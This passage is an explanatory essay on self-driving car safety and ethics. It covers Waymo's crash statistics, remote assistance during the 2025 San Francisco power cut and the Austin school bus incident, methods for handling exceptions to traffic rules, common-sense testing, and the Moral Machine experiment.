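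*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) includes many of researchers' objections to the comparison. Koopman notes that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set them off are down by 82%. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objects that the cars have mostly kept to slow city streets. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, which largely answers his objection for city driving. However, this means the figures don't cover the roads involved in the construction-zone recall.

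Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than average. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. The American average is about one death every 80 million miles. Waymo's rate is higher, but a fleet exactly as safe as the average would have at least two fatal crashes in that distance almost half the time. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around two billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

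Liu and Koopman also object to pooling results from different versions of the software. The school bus incidents illustrate the problem, because the August 2025 release introduced a new fault into cars that had years of good results. Koopman would like companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update, which would make the evidence more relevant to the cars now on the road but leave much less of it.

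Even with these reservations, Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. They can do this and still drive into a flood, because avoiding many bad crashes takes very little common sense. Those crashes happen because someone was drunk, tired, distracted or speeding, and software can avoid all of these by watching constantly and keeping to the speed limit. Liu estimates that about 95% of the situations in which self-driving cars crash or give up control would be routine for a person.

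Injury statistics also barely reflect the failures described here. The bus violations caused no collisions and the car in the creek was empty, so neither counts against the 94%. A child would have known better in both cases, but adults who know better pass school buses anyway. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car drove past an Austin school bus after remote staff gave it a wrong answer, and five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A fine may deter a driver who understands the stop arm and ignores it, but it can change software that prioritizes the wrong instruction only by getting engineers to correct it.

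A low crash rate is a strong argument for allowing these cars to carry passengers. It is much weaker evidence that they would make good moral decisions in situations their engineers had not foreseen, because the cars drove nearly all their miles in situations the engineers had foreseen.

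## San Francisco power cut, December 2025: cars that ask people for help

When a Waymo car's software can't decide what to do, the car can request help from a person. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. So many Waymo cars requested help at once that the people answering could not keep up. Stalled cars blocked junctions, public transport and an ambulance.

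### What the cars did at dark signals

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then crosses in turn, according to the company's filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). The rule is sensible, and it mostly worked. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

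In some cases, however, a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had caused no trouble in smaller power cuts. This time the cars encountered dark signals from about noon, with little sign of a problem for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests surged and the answers slowed. Waymo does not explain the timing, but the sun was setting, which may have made dark signals harder to recognise. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

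Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. If all of these had happened at dark signals, there would have been one for every four or five crossings. The true rate was lower, since Waymo says the count includes ordinary traffic jams. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

Waiting times can rise suddenly in a system like this. Suppose the staff on duty can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 50, the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after 15 minutes 150 cars are waiting and the last will wait almost four minutes. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, so certain cars may have had to move first. That order is hard to arrange if remote staff deal with each car separately.

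Phone network problems may have worsened the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular service. LightSource reports that a Waymo spokesperson at first blamed local connectivity for some of the delays. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests.

### How remote assistance works

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who was investigating the industry, Waymo explained how its cars request help. The software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently carry on. The request goes to an available agent trained in that type of question. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars.

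Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says that the agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the software has detected, with the option to rewind. The car usually asks a narrow question, such as which lane a row of oddly placed cones is meant to close. The agent can answer it, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car checks the advice against its own sensor data and may reject it.

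Waymo's agents can't steer the car. The closest they come is a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h), which they had used only in training when Waymo wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

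While it waits, the car keeps control of the driving and often resolves the question before anyone replies. If it loses the connection, it is supposed to find somewhere to pull over. Aurora's driverless lorries have a similar fallback. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that a lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if its request went unanswered.

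### Which decisions can wait for an answer

A signal between a Waymo car and an American operations centre typically takes 0.15 seconds each way, or 0.25 seconds if the agent is abroad. At 50 km/h, the car travels four to seven metres during the round trip. The agent also has to look at the scene and reply. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In five seconds, the car would cover about 70 metres.

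Remote agents cannot help with decisions the car must make in under a second, such as braking for a child. Waymo accepts this and says it did not design its requests for help to prevent collisions. In the Santa Monica crash, the car braked by itself, and the remote agent became involved only after the car had hit the child.

Remote help is only sometimes useful for decisions that allow several seconds. A gap in traffic may have closed by the time an agent approves it. Advice is more useful when it concerns something that will last a while, such as a closed lane, and the car deals with whatever changes in the meantime. Waymo gives an example in which an agent suggested a route and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to ride into its path.

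Asking a person for help works best when the car is stopped and has minutes to spare. An agent can then help with a question that calls for some judgement, such as whether to let a lorry through a blocked street by pulling into a private driveway, which Waymo's cars traditionally avoid. But this works only if someone is free to answer and the car does no harm by waiting.

### A wrong answer in Austin

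A remote agent can give the wrong answer even when one is available and has plenty of time. This happened in Austin in January 2026, when an empty Waymo car passed a school bus. In clear daylight, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove on.

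The car had recognised that it didn't understand the scene, stopped, and asked the right question. This ability is important, and it was missing in many of Waymo's recorded failures. It wasn't enough here because the car accepted the answer, even though its cameras had presumably picked up some evidence of an active school bus. A driver who saw flashing red lights would look again if a passenger said "that's not a school bus".

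Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. I agree, but the assurance is easier to keep for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent proposes a path through a parked lorry, the car's lidar shows that the path is blocked. In this incident, the agent answered "No" to a factual question that the car couldn't settle itself, and no obstacle in the road contradicted that answer.

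The office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence or was looking at outdated pictures. Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines can't explain the error, since this agent was in Michigan. A lag of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to explain it, because four other vehicles passed the stopped bus before the answer came. Because of those four drivers, Kimbrell and colleagues' method, which infers what a signal shows from how other cars behave, would also have given the wrong answer here.

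The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a final report to take one to two years. One possible precaution is to have a second agent agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. This would add a few seconds to a stop the car has already made.

### When stopping does the harm

Staying put would have been harmless in Austin, but it caused harm in San Francisco. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services, lists some of the consequences. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency admits that the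 effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut.

A planner that counts only its own car's delay can easily underestimate this kind of harm. If a car waits for two minutes in a lane that ten vehicles use every minute, twenty vehicles queue behind it and lose an average of one minute each. The total delay is 22 minutes, of which the car's own delay is only two. If one of the twenty vehicles is an ambulance, the harm may be far greater than the total delay suggests.

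Engineers could give more weight to other people's delay, but that could be dangerous. Waymo's cars drove past school buses partly because their software gave too much weight to clearing the way. An adjustment that gets a car out of an ambulance's path might also send it past a school bus's stop arm. The software has to distinguish between these situations to handle both correctly.

Recognising a power cut is a different skill from noticing that one junction is confusing. Someone who drives past three dark traffic lights in a row realises that the power is out. The next light will probably be dark too, and the emergency services will be busy, so it is especially important not to block a junction. The Waymo cars that requested confirmation repeatedly sent the same question from different junctions.

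People at Waymo were also slow to draw the conclusion. The company's own facilities had lost power by about 3 pm. It began returning some cars to their depots but kept carrying passengers for almost three more hours. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He is probably right about the quickest remedy, since managers could have taken the cars off the road. But they had to step in because the cars could not work out for themselves that the whole city was in trouble.

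Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This is a rule written in advance, and it may well be enough for the next power cut.

It would not have helped in Austin on 1 March 2026, when a gunman attacked people near a bar. A Waymo car stopped sideways across a street in the middle of a U-turn and blocked one of the ambulances rushing to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer contacted Waymo, got in and drove the car into a garage. The episode took less than three minutes, which is quick for remote assistance but still a long time for someone with a gunshot wound. The ambulance found another route, and officials said the blockage did not affect patient care.

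A few streets away, four or five more Waymo cars stood in the way while police and firefighters tried to wave them on. The Austin Chronicle reports that the traffic light went through several cycles before responders contacted remote assistance and got the cars moving. Either the cars had not requested help or they had not received a useful answer. A police lieutenant, William White, told the city council that self-driving cars were obeying traffic signals more than they obeyed the officers directing traffic. A rule that an officer's directions override the lights is simple to write, but to follow it the car has to recognise who is directing traffic and what a wave of the arm means.

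### Koopman's argument and Waymo's reply

Koopman draws a broader lesson from the power cut. "Driving is a profoundly social experience," he tells Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, and it needs computers "that know how to act like people". A passenger's account in Transport Topics illustrates this. With the lights out, people were crossing the street everywhere, and the passenger thought the car didn't know what to do. A car can wait its turn at an orderly four-way stop, but if it always waits for a clear road when pedestrians keep coming, it may never leave. A driver in that situation has to edge forward slowly and watch whether the pedestrians make room.

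Koopman also argues that even a small failure rate matters in a large fleet. He regards coping with a single dead traffic light as the bare minimum. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars manage it, 20 cars are still stuck, possibly at 20 different junctions. Human drivers make mistakes too, but different ones, whereas cars running the same software tend to fail in the same way at the same moment. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Koopman's argument leaves out that shared software also lets one good update correct every car at once, though too late for the emergency in progress.

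Waymo replies that its cars do not depend on remote staff to drive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that agents only offer information, which the car can reject. The company also points to the 7,000 crossings. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that the company forecasts demand for remote help and can bring in more agents, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). He also said that the agents' location had made no difference during the power cut. The other Waymo representative could not say how many staff the company had added to handle surges.

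The reply is convincing about ordinary days and the mechanics of driving. It is weaker on Koopman's point, because the stalled cars were physically able to cross but waited for a person to tell them that they should. Extra staff would shorten the queue in another power cut but would help little in an earthquake that brought down the phone network. The cars' fallback is to pull over, and if hundreds did so at once, they could block streets that ambulances need.

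The cars still have difficulty with human directions. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. California had banned the cars from its freeways earlier that month, partly because one had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

Regulators have mostly responded by asking for emergency plans. Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have them, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), and San Francisco wants California to require them too and to make companies test them with local agencies. Koopman would add full-scale rehearsals on the streets, like the mock disasters American airports must stage every three years. A rehearsal can reveal assumptions nobody knew they had made,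 such as that someone will always be available when a car requests help.

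## Crossing the double yellow line: rules that need exceptions

In Austin, Waymo cars obeyed traffic lights while police officers waved them on, following a rule that should have given way to something more important. Drivers often face smaller versions of this problem. Suppose a cyclist is riding slowly ahead on a two-way road with a solid double yellow line. The line forbids crossing to overtake, but the lane is too narrow to pass safely within it. A van parked in the lane creates the same problem, except that it may not move for an hour.

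Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put the cyclist case to 18 experts on automated driving. In their video, the passenger is 20 minutes from an important meeting, the cyclist is riding at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane is empty. The trip would take 40 minutes if the car stayed behind the cyclist all the way. Only one expert, the only legal specialist in the group, said that the car should stay behind. Several others said that it should cross the line. But the interviewers had asked what would happen next, so not every expert said what should happen. Some predicted that the person in the car would take control and overtake, which a passenger in a driverless taxi can't do.

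### Why neither obedience nor permission is enough

A car that never crosses the line holds up everyone behind it, and some of those drivers may try to overtake both the car and the cyclist. The experts added that many cyclists find it stressful to have a car close behind them. Safety was therefore a reason both for staying behind and for passing. A car stuck behind the parked van can't move forward at all unless it crosses the line.

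Letting the car cross whenever the opposite lane is empty could be unsafe, because the lane may not stay empty long enough for the car to pass the cyclist. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 25, and the car has to gain 30 metres on the cyclist to get past and back into its lane, passing takes a little over four seconds. In that time the car covers 60 metres and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 60, so the car needs to see at least 120 metres of clear road before it crosses. Double lines are common on bends and before the tops of hills, where they matter most because a driver often can't see that far.

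Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. The car should always put safety first. It may act pragmatically when strict obedience interferes with goals like comfort or efficiency, provided safety is fully maintained. It should obey the law by default and depart from it only within careful limits. Most drivers would probably agree with these guidelines, but an engineer still wouldn't know what to program. Overtaking always adds some risk, so a strict reading of "fully maintained" would rule it out, and one expert pointed out that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move.

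The car needs a way to tell when the exception applies. It has enough time to decide, because it can follow the cyclist for as long as its software needs.

### The duty of care

The law already allows some exceptions to traffic rules. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue that these rules are only part of what the law requires of drivers. Drivers also have an underlying duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other people on the road. The model code on which American states base their traffic laws requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, regardless of its other provisions. A Texas court has held that leaving one's lane is no offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of the bike lane.

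American law also recognises a defence of necessity. Under Florida's version, a driver may break a rule to escape a real and imminent danger they did not deliberately create, if they had no other reasonable way out and the harm avoided outweighs the harm done. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a Californian judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

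D'Amato and colleagues turn this into principles for a self-driving car:

- The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may set aside a traffic rule when a collision is imminent, no lawful action would avoid it, obeying would do more harm, and breaking the rule would not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
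- Otherwise, it obeys every rule that is explicit.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, it may do what keeps traffic moving, as long as this creates no unreasonable risk.

To make the principles usable in a planner, they draw three invisible boundaries around the car. One concerns only the comfort of the ride. Of the other two, the outer is the smallest distance from other people and objects that satisfies the duty of care, and it depends on things like speed and how slippery the road is. The inner is the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error. A collision counts as imminent only if the planner predicts that something will cross the inner boundary.

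If a pedestrian steps out and a collision is imminent, the planner first looks for a lawful trajectory that keeps everyone outside the outer boundary. If there isn't one, it looks for one that leaves the pedestrian less room but still obeys the traffic rules. It may consider crossing the double yellow line only if that fails too, and the trajectory must then end with the car driving lawfully again or safely stopped. The car may not cross if another car is coming the other way, because that would endanger somebody who had no part in the original conflict.

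These principles work well for the pedestrian but give an odd result in the everyday case. A cyclist who rides steadily ahead is in no imminent danger, so the car has to stay behind for as long as the line lasts. Yet it may be able to pass the van. Some traffic codes allow crossing the line only to avoid a hazard or obstruction, and D'Amato and colleagues say that a car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction. The difference comes from the wording of the law and has little to do with danger, since the van may hide a pedestrian and the cyclist may be in full view on a straight, empty road.

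Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who developed the principles with colleagues at Ford, defends this strictness. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says that a car should break the law only to avoid a collision, and he rejects the idea that cars should speed because people do. In his view, traffic law is how people hold self-driving cars to account. If the cars obey it, legislators can change how they drive by changing the law, which they can't count on with human drivers. Gerdes and his colleagues admit that strict obedience may slow traffic, and they want developers who think a rule is pointless to take it up with regulators.

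This is a good argument against letting each company decide which laws to follow, but it means the car must stay behind the cyclist until somebody changes the law. Some legislators have already made such a change. One of the Delft experts said that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). A car could easily be programmed with that exception, but it would then pass a cyclist at 9 mph and stay behind one at 11, even when both were equally safe to pass.

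### Ranking the rules

Engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy assumed that a car will sometimes have to break a rule, and that someone should decide in advance which one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system they used to make that decision.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means that the outcome complies with the rule, and larger numbers mean worse violations. The way a rule measures violations can change how the car drives. If a speed-limit rule gives a penalty of 1 for any speeding, then once a car has had to speed for a moment, slowing down again doesn't reduce its penalty. If the penalty is the number of seconds spent over the limit, slowing down sooner keeps it smaller.

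The rulebook then ranks the rules by importance, although it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if this condition holds:

for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less than *y*

When the rules form a single list, this means comparing two outcomes on the most important rule and moving down the list only if they tie.

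The parked van shows how this works. Suppose the planner is considering three trajectories, and the rules give them these scores:

| Rule | Wait behind the van | Squeeze past inside the lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past the obstacle (1 if still blocked) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave a metre of room (metres short) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane (seconds over the line) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

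If the rules rank in the order of the table, the car crosses the line. Waiting does worst on the first rule, getting past the obstacle, and the other two trajectories tie. Crossing the line then does better than squeezing past on the second rule, leaving room. If staying in the lane ranks above leaving room, the car squeezes past with 30 centimetres to spare and may hit somebody getting out of the van. If getting past the obstacle ranks last, the car waits until the van leaves.

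Censi and colleagues tested their research car's planner with a stationary vehicle in the way. The car crossed the lane boundary when leaving room ranked above lane-keeping, and stayed inside the lane when the ranking was reversed.

Engineers can also leave these two rules unranked. The rulebook then eliminates waiting but doesn't rank the other two trajectories. Its designers consider this an advantage, because a regulator could fix the priorities that matter most and leave the rest to manufacturers. They think priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulations after a public debate, not from engineers.

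A strict ranking doesn't allow trade-offs, however. If another path stayed in the lane and left 99 centimetres of room, the car would still drive on the wrong side of the road for five seconds to gain the last centimetre. Engineers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and combining them in a weighted sum, which the system allows. But then they have to choose the weights, as they would in a planner that weighs risks by formula.

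### Defaults and exceptions in logic

A driver might describe the cyclist case without numbers: "Normally you go round, unless something's coming." A default with an exception like this can be written directly as logic. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) does this with 35 driving rules. Learned software describes the scene, and a separate program derives an action from the description and the rules.

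They use a kind of logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. If the program has only the fact that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies. If someone then adds the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the program withdraws that conclusion. Classical logic can't do this, because adding a fact never invalidates a proof.

In plain notation, their rule for steering round an obstacle looks roughly like this:

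```
change lane left   if  an obstacle is within 20 metres in the car's lane
                   and the car cannot drive over it
                   and the car can steer round it
                   and there is no exception

exception          if  the left lane is not clear
```

Suppose the scene description includes a bicycle 15 metres ahead. The program starts from a possible action, changing lanes, and checks whether the conditions for it hold. The bicycle is an obstacle within 20 metres, and the program has stored the facts that a car can't drive over a bicycle but can steer round one. The program then tries to prove the exception, that someone is in the left lane. If it finds no evidence of this, it derives the lane change. It can also print these steps as an explanation.

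The program's weak point is that it counts the lane as clear whenever it has no evidence that anyone is there. If the camera misses a grey car in the rain, the program will derive the lane change and give a logically valid explanation for a move that causes a head-on collision. Kothawade and colleagues say that its decisions will always be correct, "provided the system modeling and system inputs are correct", which is a lot to assume. They also call the system "provably ethical", but it can prove only that an action follows from the rules, which may be bad.

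The model's printed code for this manoeuvre has no condition about road markings, so the program would treat a double yellow line like a dashed one. In one printed explanation, the program counts a lane as clear after checking a distance of 10, presumably in metres. That may be enough for merging from a near standstill into traffic going the same way, but overtaking the cyclist takes at least 120 metres.

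They timed the program on real street scenes that people had labelled by hand, so the inputs were good. On a laptop processor, it averaged 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, depending on the type of street, and took 0.87 seconds at worst. In the worst case, a car at 50 km/h would travel 12 metres before the program finished. That delay is acceptable behind a cyclist but too long when a pedestrian steps out.

Later work deals with one half of the condition or the other. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, proposes combining this kind of logic with learned perception so that the logic can correct the inputs. This is an earlier version of the method described above, which infers the colour of a traffic light from how other cars behave. In a simulated town with bad weather that the vision model had not seen in training, adding the logic raised accuracy on traffic lights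 from 48% to 95%. In a second recording, accuracy rose only from 76% to 84%, because there were fewer moments when the logic had evidence to use. The method also detected blocked lanes perfectly in two short recordings, including one in which the vision model alone was only 49% accurate. These tests are very small, and on an empty road the method has no other cars to reason from.

The rules themselves must also be right and complete. People find writing rules tedious, so one option is to have a language model do it. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, an experiment from August 2026, Claude wrote more than a thousand rules. The researchers kept the hundred or so that the simulator could carry out and dropped others, such as those about using the horn.

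The researchers did not compare the car with and without Claude's rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules made it drive better. The published measurements are of steering on curves, which a different model, GPT-5.2, helped improve by suggesting changes to the training rewards. After three rounds of suggestions, the car's typical distance from the middle of the lane fell by about 20%.

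The design also makes it hard to use a rule that permits something. If either of the two most safety-critical parts of the software recommends stopping with enough confidence, the car stops, regardless of what the rest recommends. This is a sensible precaution against a language model's mistakes, but it means that a rule such as "you may cross the line to pass a parked van" could never outweigh a confident recommendation to stop behind the van.

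### Exceptions without end

Engineers could easily add the missing road marking to AUTO-DISCERN. They could write that a solid line is an exception to the rule for changing lanes, and that a stationary obstacle is an exception to that exception. The car would then pass the parked van, but it would also pass a van stopped at the end of a queue for a red light, and drive along the wrong side of the road beside the whole queue. So the rule needs a condition that the van isn't waiting in traffic, another for school buses, and another for a van whose driver is about to step out. Even a van that is parked may have stopped because the road beyond it has collapsed.

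Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the qualification problem. Nobody can list in advance everything that would have to be true for an action to be right, because each condition has exceptions of its own. Engineers would face this problem even if rules could capture morality, which some philosophers doubt. Human drivers pass the van without working through a list or thinking about collapsed roads, yet they notice at once if people ahead are waving their arms.

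The problem remains when a rulebook ranks its rules instead of listing exceptions. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in the software they were using, and estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A new rule is certain to preserve the existing order of outcomes only if it ranks last, but an exception that matters for safety usually has to rank near the top.

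A ranking that works in one situation can also fail in the next. If the van example included an oncoming car, and a rule against collisions came first in the ranking, the planner would reject crossing the line immediately. The car would instead squeeze past with 30 centimetres to spare, because that is the only other trajectory that gets it beyond the van, although it could have waited and then crossed safely. A planner that looks about ten seconds ahead, which D'Amato and colleagues give as typical, would find that better option if the oncoming lane cleared in four seconds, but might miss it if a queue of cars took fifteen seconds to pass.

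No list covers everything, so it matters a lot what each method does in cases nobody foresaw. Under the exceptional driving principles, the car goes back to obeying the law. If a collision is imminent and no permitted trajectory avoids it, the car brakes and steers as hard as it can without endangering anyone else. This fallback limits the harm the car can do by acting, but it can leave the car stuck behind the van.

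A rulebook always produces an answer, because even among terrible outcomes some violate the rules less than others. In one experiment, the designers made two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and limited how hard the car could brake. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before hitting something. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane. The planner has no way to signal that its designers never considered a situation.

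AUTO-DISCERN's behaviour depends on which part of its knowledge is missing. If nobody has written the exception, the default applies and the car overtakes the queue. If no default fits, the rules yield no action and the engineers have to supply a fallback, which in practice is usually to stop. Stopping is automated vehicles' most common response to confusion or surprise, according to *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Stopping behind the van does little harm, but stopping halfway past it, on the wrong side of a double line, is dangerous.

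An alternative is to give the software the reasons behind the rules and let it work out the exceptions. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tried this with vision-language models and the same cyclist, in a scene adapted from footage of a Tesla. They had the models decide what to do with and without a set of human reasons in the instructions, and varied details such as how soon an oncoming car would arrive and how long the self-driving car had been waiting. With the reasons, the models' decisions moved closer to what experts recommended, but the models responded to some details more than others.

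This approach is closer to real-time ethical reflection than anything else described here, because it decides by weighing reasons in a particular scene. People still chose those reasons, and agreement with experts on one well-studied case is weak evidence of how the car would handle the collapsed road. But a car behind a cyclist has time to run a slow model, so this is a good situation in which to try it.

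### Testing for common sense

If every method fails somewhere, someone has to find the failures before the car is on the road. In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) propose making common sense part of the test of whether a car follows the rules of the road. Examiners presume that a person who passes a driving test has enough common sense to behave ethically in situations the test left out. De Freitas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on rulebooks, argue that examiners probably shouldn't presume the same of cars.

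Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* calls for a car's behaviour to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. If a car crosses a double yellow line to pass a cyclist, safe behaviour would mean leaving enough room and seeing far enough ahead. Predictable behaviour might mean signalling early and not hesitating halfway past. A reasonable car wouldn't follow the cyclist for 20 minutes on a clear, straight road, or overtake just before it had to turn off.

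The criteria can conflict. A car that never crosses the line is very predictable and uniform, but not very reasonable. The testers would have to decide which criterion matters more, and would then be ranking rules much as the designers of a rulebook do.

As with the school buses and floods, the test should include pairs of similar scenes that call for different actions. The examiners could show the car a parked van and then one at the end of a queue, or a cyclist on a straight road and then the same cyclist just before the top of a hill. The test would probably soon reveal AUTO-DISCERN's missing road marking, as well as any rulebook that makes the car squeeze past vans. The examiners wouldn't need to know which method the car used.

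A good result would be harder to interpret, because the car might only be repeating a learned response. An explanation from the car wouldn't settle the matter, since AUTO-DISCERN can explain a lane change well even when it has missed an oncoming car. A car that handles 300 randomly chosen scenes without a mistake could also still be failing in about one scene out of a hundred, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that estimate applies only to the kinds of scene the examiners thought to include, and they, like the engineers, can't list every exception.

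## The unavoidable crash and the Moral Machine experiment

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly concerned a rare situation, in which the car will harm someone whatever it does. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches a pedestrian crossing. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

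Dilemmas like this come from the trolley problem, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. A runaway tram is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most philosophers think the bystander may divert it. In a second version, the bystander can stop the tram only by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path. Most people think that is wrong, although one person dies to save five in both versions. They evidently care about how a death happens as well as how many people die.

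### Forty million answers

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked the public what a self-driving car should do when a crash is unavoidable. Their website showed visitors two pictures, one of the outcome if the car stayed on course and one of the outcome if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested differences between the groups at risk, with two dilemmas each for number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species (some characters were dogs and cats). The remaining dilemma was random. The software also varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These variations made about 26 million different dilemmas possible. Between June 2016 and December 2017, the site collected 39.61 million decisions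 from 233 countries and territories.

Because the software varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. They calculated how much more often visitors spared characters with a feature than characters without it, averaged over everything else. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points, so visitors spared the younger group about three times out of four. The other two strongest preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Visitors only weakly preferred to let the car stay on course. When the researchers ranked individual characters, babies in pushchairs came top and criminals came below dogs.

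The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and respondents there had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Respondents in the Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some places with French ties, had a stronger preference for sparing the young and women, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Respondents from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally.

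The 2.3 million visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any country. Only 27% of the roughly 586,000 who gave personal details were women, and most visitors were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Reweighting the American answers to match the national population left nearly all the preferences in the same order, but it can't correct for visitors' interest in self-driving cars.

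A bigger problem is that the Moral Machine site gave visitors no way to say that a feature shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how companies should program self-driving cars. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when others were also offered equal treatment, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

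Awad and colleagues replied that the equal option sounded attractive because it didn't mention killing. When Bigman and Gray reworded it, support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The Moral Machine website had also let visitors state their preferences on sliders, with equality in the middle. Most who used them still favoured the young, but on sex, fitness and social status the most common answer was equality. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers. Saving more lives is popular however researchers ask, but the preference for the young depends heavily on the question. Germany's official guidelines rule out weighing age or other personal traits.

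### What the car would have to know

Awad and colleagues gave the car perfect information, which they call "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the experiment manageable. To face the same choice on a real street, a car would have to know four things:

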